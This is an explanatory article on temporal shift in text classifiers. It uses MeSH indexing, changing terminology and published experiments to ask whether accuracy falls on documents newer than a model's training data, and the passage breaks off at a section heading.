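# Temporal shift in deployed text models: how changing terminology makes predictions on newer documents less reliable

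## How a text model meets documents newer than its training data

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to documents, such as subject headings to research papers or topics to news stories. Most classifiers today learn from examples that people have already labelled. Those examples all predate the program's release, but many of the documents it labels come later, when a field may have coined names for new things and put old names to new uses. The *training period* is the span of publication dates that the training data cover, and *temporal shift* is any difference between documents from that period and later ones that affects a model's predictions. Temporal shift can reduce accuracy, but researchers disagree about how large the loss is, whether new terminology causes it, and how to detect or repair it.

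### A classifier from training to use

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) indexes biomedical journal articles in its MEDLINE database, which people search through PubMed. It labels the articles with topics from the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a thesaurus that NLM revises every year. Human indexers chose the labels for decades, until automated indexing took over in 2022. According to NLM's *Use of MeSH in Indexing*, the current algorithm is a neural network called MTIX.

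NLM trained MTIX on millions of article records published between 2007 and 2022. It learned from these records how an article's title, abstract, journal name, publication year and indexing year relate to the headings assigned to it. After training, its parameters (the numbers it uses to turn an input into a prediction) stay fixed. Unless NLM has retrained MTIX since, it predicts headings for a 2025 paper using only what it learned from articles published by 2022.

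NLM had based the program that MTIX replaced on a dictionary of headings, synonyms and trigger phrases, with rules that people wrote and refined over many years. When a new drug or virus appeared, somebody could add its name to the dictionary. A neural network has no such entry to edit, so until somebody trains it on papers that contain the new name, the name affects its predictions only through what the string and the words around it have in common with older text.

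OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research works, has around 4,500 topics. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, a model scores every topic for each work, and the highest-scoring one becomes the work's primary topic. OpenAlex published the files of its first topic classifier in May 2024 (OpenAlex, 2024) and has since replaced that classifier with a new one. Between the release and the replacement, the first model stayed the same while the literature kept changing.

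### How fast the words change

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. They searched the papers for 20.9 million terms taken from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections, and compared the top 1,000 computer science terms of 2015 with those of 2025. Some of their AI-related terms follow; a dash means that the term was outside the top 1,000.

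| Term | Rank in 2015 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| machine learning | 6 | 6 |
| large language models | – | 21 |
| llms | – | 25 |
| language model | 970 | 28 |
| deep learning | 152 | 31 |
| fine tuning | 771 | 41 |
| chatgpt | – | 195 |
| data mining | 85 | 239 |
| convolutional neural networks | 179 | 308 |
| image processing | 133 | 491 |
| hallucination | – | 521 |

The published ranking covers only AI-related terms, so it probably overstates the turnover of terms in computer science as a whole. A term that enters the ranking also may not be new. "Reinforcement learning" rose from outside the top 1,000 in 2015 to 77th in 2025, but the term was already decades old in 2015.

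A *new term* is a word or phrase that is absent from the training data or very rare in it, such as "ChatGPT" for a model trained on data up to 2015. A *reused term* appears in the training data but has since taken on another meaning or another typical label. For example, "hallucination" in a 2025 computer science paper usually means a false statement that a language model generated.

News vocabulary also changes quickly. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, found that about 27 percent of the distinct words in each month of a large English news collection had never occurred in the training period. That figure counts rare and common words equally. In a second news collection, they kept only words that occurred at least 50 times in the test articles of 2018 and 2019 and were either missing from the training data or at least five times rarer there. The resulting 287 words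 occurred 87,636 times in the 24,000 test articles. At the collection's average length of 551 words per article, that is roughly 0.7 percent of the running text. New words can therefore be a large part of the vocabulary but a very small part of the text, so how much harm they do is debatable.

### How a model represents text

A model computes with numbers, so some procedure has to turn the text into numbers first. One long-established way is to count words. The developer draws up a list of words from the training documents, often keeping only the most frequent, and each document becomes a row of counts, one per listed word. A simple classifier then learns a weight for every pair of word and label and computes

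score(label) = b(label) + Σ count(word) × weight(word, label)

where b is a constant for each label and the sum runs over the listed words. The label with the highest score wins. If the list dates from 2015, an abstract that contains "LLMs" nine times gets nothing from those nine occurrences. The prediction rests on the other words, and these may well be enough, since "neural", "training" and "text" point towards computer science anyway.

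Word-level neural language models replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "out-of-vocabulary" symbol, as Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues explain in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022). The name of a new virus, the name of a new drug and a misspelling therefore all become the same symbol. Word-level methods also need very large vocabularies, and according to *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), developers now use subwords in practice.

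A subword *tokenizer* cuts text into units, or *tokens*, from a fixed list of words and word fragments. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted a data-compression technique, byte pair encoding, to build that list. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" and "h" are the commonest pair, "th" joins the list, and a few rounds later "th" and "e" may merge into "the". Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare words stay in pieces. The developer decides how many merges to make and so how long the list becomes. For BERT, a widely used language model whose makers trained it on Wikipedia and books, the list has about 30,000 entries, as Gu, Tinn and colleagues note in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical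 Natural Language Processing* (2020). (BERT uses a variant called WordPiece, which picks merges by likelihood rather than by raw frequency.)

A text model can represent a string that never occurred in its training data because its tokenizer can split the string into shorter tokens. For example, *ANNA* (2022) shows that BERT's tokenizer splits "COVID-19" into CO, VI, D, a hyphen and 19. The model has an *embedding* for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training, and its later layers adjust that list according to the surrounding tokens.

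Whether subword pieces help a model depends on the word. In one set of biomedical texts, 82 percent of the words ending in "-ia" belong to the name of a disease, according to *Inexpensive Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models* (2020). BERT's tokenizer splits "dementia" into "dem", "ent" and "ia", and the last piece is a useful clue. But "euthymia" ends in the same piece, so the model is likely to misclassify it as a disease. *CancerBERT* (2021) describes a case where the pieces are almost uninformative: the breast cancer gene HER2 is split into "HER" and "2", and the embeddings of those two tokens do not combine into anything close to the gene's meaning. Splitting words into more tokens also reduces how much text a model can process at once, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that longer sequences make it harder for a model to keep track of context.

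Counting the pieces a tokenizer splits words into is a poor way to find new terms, because old words can be split too. BERT's tokenizer breaks "naloxone", a long-established medicine, into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven, because both are rare in the general text used to build its vocabulary. Counting pieces also misses new terms made of common words, such as "large language models", which a tokenizer from 2015 would have passed through as ordinary text.

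Developers train BERT and similar models in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. BERT's procedure picks 15 percent of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the original tokens better. Many other language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as abstracts with their headings. Between the two stages, a developer can add *continued pretraining* on more unlabelled text, for instance from recent years.

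The vocabulary normally stays fixed after pretraining, as *Infusing clinical knowledge into tokenisers for language models* (2024) points out, so a classifier's vocabulary, pretraining text and labels may all date from different times. Someone who fine-tunes the original BERT on this year's abstracts gets a classifier with current labels but a pre-pandemic vocabulary. Developers can extend the vocabulary, but only as a deliberate step. *RobBERT-2022* (2022) added 2,774 tokens to a Dutch model's vocabulary to catch up with three years of change, because the earlier tokenizer had no entry for "corona" or "COVID-19".

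### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the text of a document and y for its correct label. P(x) is then the probability of meeting a given text, P(y) the share of documents with a given label, and P(y|x) the probability that label y is correct for text x. The joint probability of text and label splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the standard definitions, one factor changes while the other stays fixed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives similar definitions.

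Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. The word "delve" is a simple example. Bekkerman and colleagues found that it was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and declined sharply in 2025, a pattern they link to the use of language models as writing aids. This changed the inputs to a topic classifier, but the correct label for a paper on protein folding is the same whether or not the paper uses the word.

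Under *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. In trend lines that Bekkerman and colleagues fitted to papers from North America on the preprint server arXiv, the yearly number of computer science papers grew by about 1,200 a year up to 2022 and by about 3,500 a year afterwards. The number of mathematics papers fell by about 50 a year, then grew by about 150 a year. Computer science therefore makes up a rising share of the papers that a classifier has to sort by discipline. The ranking above shows that the language of computer science papers has changed too, so this is not strictly label shift. Most real collections mix several kinds of shift.

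*Concept shift* means that the correct label for the same text changes. In the notation of *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), P(y|x) differs between the two periods while P(x) does not. One example from MeSH involves tauopathies, brain diseases such as Alzheimer's that involve the protein tau. Nentidis, Krithara and colleagues report in *What is all this new MeSH about?* (2021) that indexers filed articles on these diseases under "tau Proteins" from 1997 until 2002, when NLM introduced a separate heading, "Tauopathies", and placed it elsewhere in the hierarchy. The correct heading for the same abstract was therefore different in 2002 than in 2001. They also found that only about 25 percent of the headings added over fifteen years stood for newly emerging concepts, and that older headings had already covered the rest.

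*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type of dataset shift for any learning system because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Extra inputs can help with changes inside the training period. Before "Adenocarcinoma of Lung" became a heading in 2019, articles on it carried "Adenocarcinoma" and "Lung Neoplasms". MTIX's training data include both practices, and the network can use the indexing year to separate them. But it has no examples to learn from for a heading that NLM introduces after the training data end.

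The types of shift can be difficult to tell apart in practice. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for temporal shift, observe that "neural network attack" began as a popular keyword in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. This looks like concept shift, but label shift alone could produce a similar change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase always occurs in 2 percent of security papers and 1 percent of machine learning papers. While the two fields are equally large, two thirds of the papers with the phrase belong to security. Once machine learning is four times as large, two thirds belong to machine learning, so P(y|x) has reversed even though each field uses the phrase at the same rate as before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes the medical equivalent, in which a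 pandemic makes a disease more probable for a patient with given symptoms. A change in a term's typical label is therefore weak evidence that people have begun to use the term differently.

### Scores, confidence and calibration

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct, and it suits tasks with one label per document. MEDLINE articles have several headings each, so they are scored on precision and recall instead. *Precision* is the share of the headings assigned by the model that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct headings that the model assigned. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A precision of 90 and a recall of 60 give an F1 of 72, below the plain average of 75, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower value.

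*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. It needs no labels:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) / N)

where P(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text and N is the text's length. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Bagdasaryan and colleagues recommend counting N in words when two models use different tokenizers, since the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. They also warn that evaluations of word-level models often skip out-of-vocabulary words, which flatters the model with the most gaps. That matters a good deal when the words in question are the new ones.

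Most classifiers assign a probability to each label, and the probability of the predicted label is the model's *confidence*. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 800 of every 1,000 papers it labels with 80 percent confidence have the right label. A model can become less accurate and stay calibrated if its confidence falls to match, and an indexing service could then send the low-confidence papers to a person for review. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls, this check will miss many of the wrong labels.

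### Random splits and splits by date

To estimate how well a model will do, a developer trains it on some labelled documents and tests it on the rest, which are usually chosen at random. Yao and colleagues' benchmark includes about two million arXiv titles from 2007 to 2022, each labelled with one of 172 subject categories. A random split puts titles from 2022 in both the training and test sets, so the training data already includes the names that were fashionable that year and the categories authors chose for papers that used them.

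A deployed model has to label papers that do not exist when its training ends. Splitting the data by date reproduces that condition. The developer picks a cut-off date, trains on everything up to it and tests on everything after it. Yao and colleagues use this as their main procedure. To imitate an organisation that updates its model often, they also run a rolling version, which updates the model at each time step and tests it on the next few.

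Lazaridou and colleagues argue for splitting data by date because text is a time series, so a model trained on earlier text should be tested on later text. With random splits, test material can also end up in the training data when both come from the same months.

A model may score badly on the later documents in a dated split partly because those documents are harder for reasons unrelated to time. Months with longer articles, for instance, give higher perplexity. To isolate the effect of time, Lazaridou and colleagues trained two models on equal amounts of text and tested both on the same documents from 2018 and 2019. One model's training text stopped in September 2017. The other's continued into the test period, which supplied 14.5 percent of the training documents in the case of arXiv abstracts. Because the test documents are the same, the gap between the two models' scores measures how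 much the lack of recent text worsens predictions.

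## The case that models lose accuracy steadily over time

Some researchers think temporal shift is a problem for almost every deployed text model. They argue that language changes continuously, so a model trained on text up to some date fits new text a little less well each month. On this view, a model can go out of date without a pandemic or other upheaval, and developers underestimate the loss of accuracy because they test on random splits.

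A random split assumes that documents are *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. Accuracy on a randomly chosen tenth of the documents would then be a fair estimate of accuracy on future documents. But documents from the same month share events, names and topics, and a deployed model has no training documents from the months it has to label.

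Thomas and colleagues compare this with an early handwriting recognition competition, in which the training samples came from US Census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with error rates below 1 percent on held-out samples from the Census workers did much worse on the students' handwriting. Yann LeCun later rearranged the samples into the MNIST dataset, putting both groups of writers in both the training and the test data. That was possible because the students' handwriting already existed, whereas nobody can add next year's papers to this year's training data. A test that mixes dates therefore hides a mismatch that will still be there when the model is used.

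If this view is right, a model without recent text should do worse than an otherwise equal model that has it, and the gap should widen as the test documents get newer.

### Equal amounts of text from different dates

Lazaridou and colleagues tested both predictions with the two language models described above, which had the same design and 287 million parameters each. The out-of-date model's training text stopped in September 2017. For the up-to-date model, they collected the same amount of text by working backwards from the end of 2019 and leaving out the test documents, so its training set included the newest documents but lacked some of the oldest. The test set held 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019.

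The comparison used arXiv abstracts and two collections of English news. The second column of the table gives the share of the up-to-date model's training documents that came from the two test years.

| Collection | Share from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, out-of-date model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
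| arXiv abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

On arXiv abstracts, the up-to-date model assigned the correct next word an average probability (geometric mean) of about 4.7 percent, compared with about 4.3 percent for the out-of-date model. This modest loss is averaged over many ordinary words that both models predict about equally well. On words that had recently become frequent in the smaller news collection, the out-of-date model's perplexity was almost five times its overall perplexity.

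The up-to-date model had far more text from the test years in the larger news collection than in the smaller one, so it had a bigger advantage there. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases on that collection and on arXiv to this difference. The three increases therefore do not show that news changes faster than science, or that one news collection changes faster than the other.

Measured month by month, the out-of-date model's perplexity exceeded the up-to-date model's by a margin that grew over the two years on all three collections. Within the news text, the margin grew faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics.

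Two years of test data could be unusual, so the researchers repeated the experiment on five test periods, each starting a year earlier than the last, and found a similar pattern in each. They also kept the 2018–2019 test documents and trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, with training periods ending at six-month intervals back to September 2012. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between training and test data grew, even beyond two years. In German news, the out-of-date model's perplexity was 30.87, 15 percent higher than the up-to-date model's 26.79. A model with 60 percent more parameters had lower perplexity overall but went out of date at the same rate.

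This is good evidence that language models fit text less well as it gets further from their training period. The size of the gap is weaker evidence of how much performance a deployed model loses, because no deployed model could match the up-to-date one. When that model predicts an article from January 2018, it has already trained on other articles from the same month and from the following two years. The gap directly measures how much a test overstates a model's performance when the training and test dates overlap, as they do in random splits.

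Perplexity also doesn't measure accuracy. A topic classifier needs only enough of an abstract to choose the right label, so it may be correct even if it would have predicted many of the words badly. Researchers have to test models on labelled tasks to show that accuracy falls too.

### A score for points lost per year

In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) divided the labelled data for each of eight tasks into periods with about the same number of examples. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-2 separately on each period and tested each model on documents from the same and other periods. All the models for a task started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so differences between their scores come from the date of the labelled examples. Each result is an average over five training runs.

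As in the perplexity experiment, the test documents stay the same while the training period varies. If S(t′→t) is the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t, then S(t→t) is the score of a model whose training and test data come from the same period. The difference between the two is the cost of training on the wrong period. To summarise many such differences in one number, Luu and colleagues first compute

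D(t′→t) = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

where sign(t′ − t) is −1 if the training data are older than the test data and +1 if they are newer. Without the sign, a plot of the losses against the training period would form a V, with its lowest point at the test period, and a straight line would fit it badly. The sign turns the losses for older training data into negative numbers and leaves those for newer training data positive. If accuracy falls with distance in both directions, D then rises from left to right, roughly along a line.

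Least squares, the usual method for finding the straight line closest to a set of data, gives that line. Its slope is the number of points lost per unit of time for that test period. The average slope over all test periods is the task's *temporal degradation score*.

The task with the highest score shows how this works. Luu and colleagues collected tweets by US politicians from 2015 to 2020 and trained models to predict from a single tweet whether its author was a Republican or a Democrat. These are the F1 scores for the first and last years:

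| Training year | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

Take 2020 as the test year. The model trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4 and the model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0, a difference of −29.6. The training data are older than the test data, so the sign is −1 and

D(2015→2020) = −(−29.6) × (−1) = −29.6

D(2020→2020) is zero by definition, so the line from −29.6 in 2015 to 0 in 2020 rises by 5.9 points a year. For the test year 2015, the same steps give D(2020→2015) = 45.6 and a slope of 9.1 points a year. The two slopes average 7.5. The published score, which also uses the years in between, is 7.72.

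### Results on eight tasks

The table below gives the score for each task. The last two columns come from the raw results for the first and last periods, and show how many points a model lost compared with one trained on the same period as the test documents. The points are F1 for seven tasks and Rouge-L for summarisation. Rouge-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's summary.

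| Task | Years | Score | Loss, old model on new text | Loss, new model on old text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party of a tweet's author | 2015–2020 | 7.72 | 29.6 | 45.6 |
| Publisher of a news article | 2009–2016 | 5.46 | 35.8 | 22.8 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 2009–2020 | 1.79 | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Summary of a news article | 2009–2016 | 1.38 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Framing of a news article | 2009–2016 | 0.98 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
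| Type of a name in a tweet | 2014–2019 | 0.96 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Type of a scientific term | 1980–2016 | 0.67 | 15.3 | 7.6 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 2013–2019 | 0.26 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Luu and colleagues describe the score in some places as a loss per year and in others as a loss per period. These are the same for the political party and restaurant review tasks, where a period is one year. For the other tasks, the raw results fit a loss per year better. In the publisher task, for example, the two losses average 29.3 points across six years, which is about 5 points per year or 10 points per two-year period. The published score of 5.46 is closer to the yearly figure.

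The two science tasks use computer science abstracts. In the conference task, a model decides from an abstract whether the paper appeared at AAAI or ICML, two large AI conferences. A model trained on papers from 2009–2011 had an F1 of 72.0 on papers from 2018–2020, compared with 85.0 for a model trained on papers from the later period. The term task asks whether a phrase such as "deep Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) subnetwork" names a method, a task, a metric, a material or something else. Its score is only 0.67 points a year, but the data cover more than three decades. A model trained on abstracts from 1980–1999 had an F1 of 57.2 on those from 2010–2016, compared with 72.5 for a model trained on the later abstracts.

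Even a loss of one point can matter in some tasks. When Luu and colleagues wrote, the three best summarisation systems on the public leaderboard for their news dataset scored within one point of each other. A year's difference in training data therefore lowered scores more, on average, than using the third-best system instead of the best.

Part of the loss on the political task may come from a change in the proportions of labels rather than in language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that learned from 2015 tweets to predict "Republican" for ambiguous text would often be wrong in 2020 even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Label proportions also shifted noticeably in the conference and framing tasks. Such shifts cannot explain the loss on the publisher task, which has the second-highest score even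 though Luu and colleagues sampled equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

A model can lose a lot of accuracy without losing it steadily. A slope gives an average rate, so it is positive whether a model loses two points every year or ten points in one year and none in the others. Luu and colleagues report that most tasks with a loss showed a linear trend, and they give a correlation coefficient for each, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. The coefficient is between 0.74 and 0.98 for every task except restaurant reviews, where it is 0.30. But one sudden drop halfway through four periods would produce a correlation of 0.89, so a value around 0.9 for a task with four periods could reflect either pattern. The political task, with six years of data and a correlation of 0.98, is much better evidence of a steady decline.

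The experiment probably also overstates how much accuracy a well-run service would lose, since each model was trained on data from only one period. A service that kept all its old labels would have more training data from a wider range of dates, and Luu and colleagues expect models trained on such data to do better. They used single periods to keep the amount of training data equal. Continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the test period recovered little of the lost accuracy.

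### A model for each year of web text

Thomas and colleagues applied the same idea to pretraining and to much more recent text. They used three large pretraining datasets: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but were filtered differently. The datasets start in 2013 and end in 2025, 2022 and 2024 respectively. For every year in each dataset, the team pretrained a new 411-million-parameter model on about 8.2 billion tokens from that year alone, then measured how well it predicted text from every other year.

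Their measure is *loss*, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model pretrained on year s, the *excess loss* is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The second term is the loss of the model pretrained on the test year. Some years' text is harder for any model to predict, and subtracting this term removes most of that difference. In the arXiv experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues, the same kind of subtraction gives ln(23.07/21.38), or about 0.076 per word.

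Excess loss is zero when the training and test years are the same, because the two terms are then identical. In all three collections, it was small between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the gap between training and test years widened. Thomas and colleagues report one training run per model, but chance differences between runs would be unlikely to produce the same smooth pattern in three collections. Of the experiments described here, this one most directly supports the idea of gradual change, because it covers each year separately for a decade or more.

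Excess loss was also larger when the training year came before the test year. A model pretrained on 2014 text would be expected to do worse on 2022 text than a 2022 model does on 2014 text, when each is compared with a model pretrained on text from the test year. Thomas and colleagues relate this to time running in one direction. Nobody writing in 2014 could mention COVID-19 or ChatGPT, but people writing in 2022 still discussed the events and products of 2014. Common Crawl adds to the effect because it dates pages by when they were collected, so a 2022 crawl can include pages written in 2014 that are still online.

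The results of Luu and colleagues mostly agree. In five of their eight tasks, including both science tasks, the old model lost more on new text than the new model lost on old text. The reverse was true for political party and summarisation, and restaurant reviews showed almost no loss in either direction. Where this asymmetry holds, deployed models face the larger loss, because they are always trained on older text than they are used on.

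A change in how Common Crawl gathers pages makes these results harder to interpret. In 2017 it began to add pages up to two links away from the million most popular websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu that year and tripled in the other two collections. All three also had their sharpest yearly change in the mix of subjects in 2017. Later crawls therefore include kinds of website that were rare or missing in the training data of a model pretrained on a crawl from before 2017, so the model's excess loss would rise even if people had not changed how they write.

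The crawl's expansion may also explain some of the asymmetry. The wider crawl probably includes the older kinds of site too, so a model pretrained on it should do better on the narrow crawl than a model pretrained on the narrow crawl does on the wider one. Excess loss between two years on the same side of 2017 is therefore clearer evidence that the text itself changed than excess loss between, say, 2014 and 2020.

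Other measurements suggest that the expansion is only part of the explanation. Thomas and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each year's documents. The distance from the 2013 average grew almost every year in every collection, both before and after 2017. Within a single collection, it eventually became about as large as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013. Average quality scores from the filters used to build FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline stayed nearly constant, so a change in filtering is an unlikely cause. Machine-written text probably contributed in the most recent years, but the other trends had begun years earlier. An automatic detector's estimate of how much text came from AI was flat until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose sharply in the two collections that extend beyond that date.

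Whether writers have changed or the crawl has, the effect on a deployed service is the same, because the model receives text unlike its training data. The distinction matters for the claim that accuracy falls steadily, because a change in collection policy is a single event, and another collection might have none or several.

### When a random split rewards a shortcut

The experiments so far compare models from different periods, but a random split can also badly mislead the developers of a single model. Baumgartner, Lu and colleagues (2008) describe a case from biomedical text mining in *Concept recognition for extracting protein interaction relations from biomedical text*. They had entered BioCreative II, a shared evaluation in which research groups built systems for the same tasks. One task was to decide whether an article was relevant to people who collect reports of interactions between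 proteins.

The group's best classifier took sequences of one to five words as input. It had an F1 of 94.8 in tenfold cross-validation, which splits the training data into ten parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other nine. On the official test articles, its F1 was about 20 points lower. Cross-validation is meant to detect models that have merely memorised their training data, and in the group's earlier work it had been a much better guide to test performance.

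Baumgartner and colleagues then checked the articles' publication dates. All the positive training articles, those about protein interactions, dated from 2005 or 2006. The negative ones came from a wider range of years centred on 2001, and only about 10 percent were from 2005 or 2006. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising recent articles, whatever they were about. Cross-validation could not reveal this shortcut, because all ten parts had the same imbalance. In the official test set, however, 91 percent of the articles were from 2006, so signs of a recent date no longer separated the two classes. The classifier labelled 458 of the 750 test articles as positive, which fits this explanation.

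The shortcut may have come from changing terminology. The names of laboratory methods for detecting protein interactions, such as "yeast two hybrid" and "co-immunoprecipitation", were among the most important inputs. These names are relevant to the task, but they can also indicate when an article appeared, because methods go in and out of fashion. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that a classifier should instead register whether an article mentions any such method. They present the date bias as a possible cause and did not retrain the classifier on articles with matching dates to confirm it.

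The organisers assembled the training data in a way that tied labels to dates, and that link disappeared in the test set. The negative training articles were mostly older than the test articles, while the positive ones came from the same years as most of the test set. The 20-point gap therefore doesn't measure how fast biomedical language changes. A working service can have the same problem if its positive examples come from recent curation and its negative examples from an older archive. Baumgartner and colleagues add that earlier work on another biomedical dataset, from the TREC 2004 Genomics track, found a similar gap of about 12 points.

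## The case that the loss depends on the task and the measurement

Other researchers doubt that text models generally get worse with age. New words make a classifier less accurate only if they affect which label it picks. People still call a good meal "delicious", which may be why Luu and colleagues found almost no loss on restaurant reviews. Pretraining also teaches a model many words that don't appear in its labelled examples. On this view, a pretrained model can keep its accuracy for years if the correct labels don't depend on the date, and some reported losses come from study design.

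### Getting worse and falling behind

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, separate two effects that are easy to confuse. *Deterioration* means that a fixed model scores lower on later documents than on earlier ones. The *benefit of adaptation* is how much better a model trained on newer data does on the same later documents. A model can fall behind newer models without getting worse, as in these invented scores:

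| Training year | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80 | 80 | 81 |
| 2022 | – | 84 | 85 |
| 2024 | – | – | 88 |

Each row follows one model over time. The 2020 model does not deteriorate, since its score goes from 80 to 81. Each column compares models on the same documents, and on those from 2025 the 2024 model beats the 2020 model by 7 points. Both can happen because a recently trained model scores 88 in 2025, whereas a recently trained model scored only 80 in 2021. Perhaps the later documents are longer or contain clearer clues. In general,

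change in old model's score = change in recently trained model's score − benefit of adaptation

Here that is 1 = 8 − 7. If recently trained models always scored the same, the old model's score would fall by exactly the benefit of adaptation.

Most of the evidence for a steady loss measures the benefit of training on newer data, because Lazaridou and colleagues and Luu and colleagues compared models from different periods on the same test documents. A large gap between those models doesn't show that the older one has become less accurate since its release. Some models do worse than newer ones and also lose accuracy over time, as the model trained on 2015 tweets did in the political party task.

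Perplexity is an even less direct measure of task performance. Agarwal and Nenkova cite Röttger and Pierrehumbert, who found that perplexity can change a lot while performance on a classification task changes only a little.

### Four tasks, measured both ways

Agarwal and Nenkova chose four English tasks in which the correct label does not depend on when someone uses the model. Two used *New York Times* text from 1987 to 2004. In one, the model restored capital letters in sentences, and in the other it assigned an article to one of eight sections, such as Sports or Business, from its first 50 words. The third task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in tweets from 2014 to 2019, and the fourth was to decide whether an Amazon review from 2001 to 2018 was positive or negative. The newspaper and review data were grouped into three-year periods.

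For each task, the researchers trained a separate model on each period except the last and tested it on all later periods, using equal amounts of text from each period. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text.

| Task | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, last period | Newest model, last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
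| Capital letters in news | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of a news article | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The oldest model's scores rose on two tasks and fell on the other two, while the newest model beat it on all four. Agarwal and Nenkova also compared each model's later scores with its score on the first period after its training data, and averaged the differences over all the training and test periods. The only statistically significant drop was 3.7 points, on the news section task. Sentiment scores rose significantly, by 2.5 points. Adaptation improved scores significantly on every task, from 0.4 points for capital letters to 5.8 for news sections.

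This is good evidence that deterioration is not universal. It is less reassuring for a service that indexes documents by subject, because performance did deteriorate on the task most like subject indexing.

### What pretraining contributes

The researchers repeated the experiment with other ways of representing words. GloVe assigns each word one fixed list of numbers learned from web text, and ELMo adjusts the numbers to the surrounding words. They also trained a network that started from random numbers and so learned only from the labelled examples. These are the results for names in tweets:

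| Word representation | Latest possible pretraining text | 2014 model on 2015 | 2014 model on 2019 | 2018 model on 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 21.8 | 10.1 | 23.9 |
| GloVe | 2014 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 63.0 |
| ELMo with GloVe | 2014 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT | 2018 | 64.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |

Without pretraining, the model trained on 2014 tweets lost more than half its score by 2019. A network without pretraining learns nothing about a politician's name if the name is missing from the labelled tweets. Pretraining can give the name a representation close to those of other politicians, so the classifier may still label it as a person. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that most early studies of temporal effects used word counts, which contain no information from pretraining. That could explain why those studies found more deterioration.

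However, BERT and RoBERTa's pretraining text overlaps in time with the test tweets, an advantage no deployed model has. The table therefore can't show whether they held up because they had more text and better designs or because they were pretrained on recent text.

Agarwal and Nenkova give several reasons to think the overlap matters little. Models using GloVe and ELMo did not deteriorate significantly on the tweets, although the pretraining text was older. On Amazon reviews from 2016 to 2018, which are also newer than that text, their average scores rose by 1.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. RoBERTa deteriorated on news sections even though its pretraining text covered the test years. Recent pretraining text is therefore unlikely to explain every result in the table. But Agarwal and Nenkova ran the checks without overlap only on GloVe and ELMo, and did not test a model like BERT on documents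 written entirely after its pretraining.

### How a study's design can create or hide a loss

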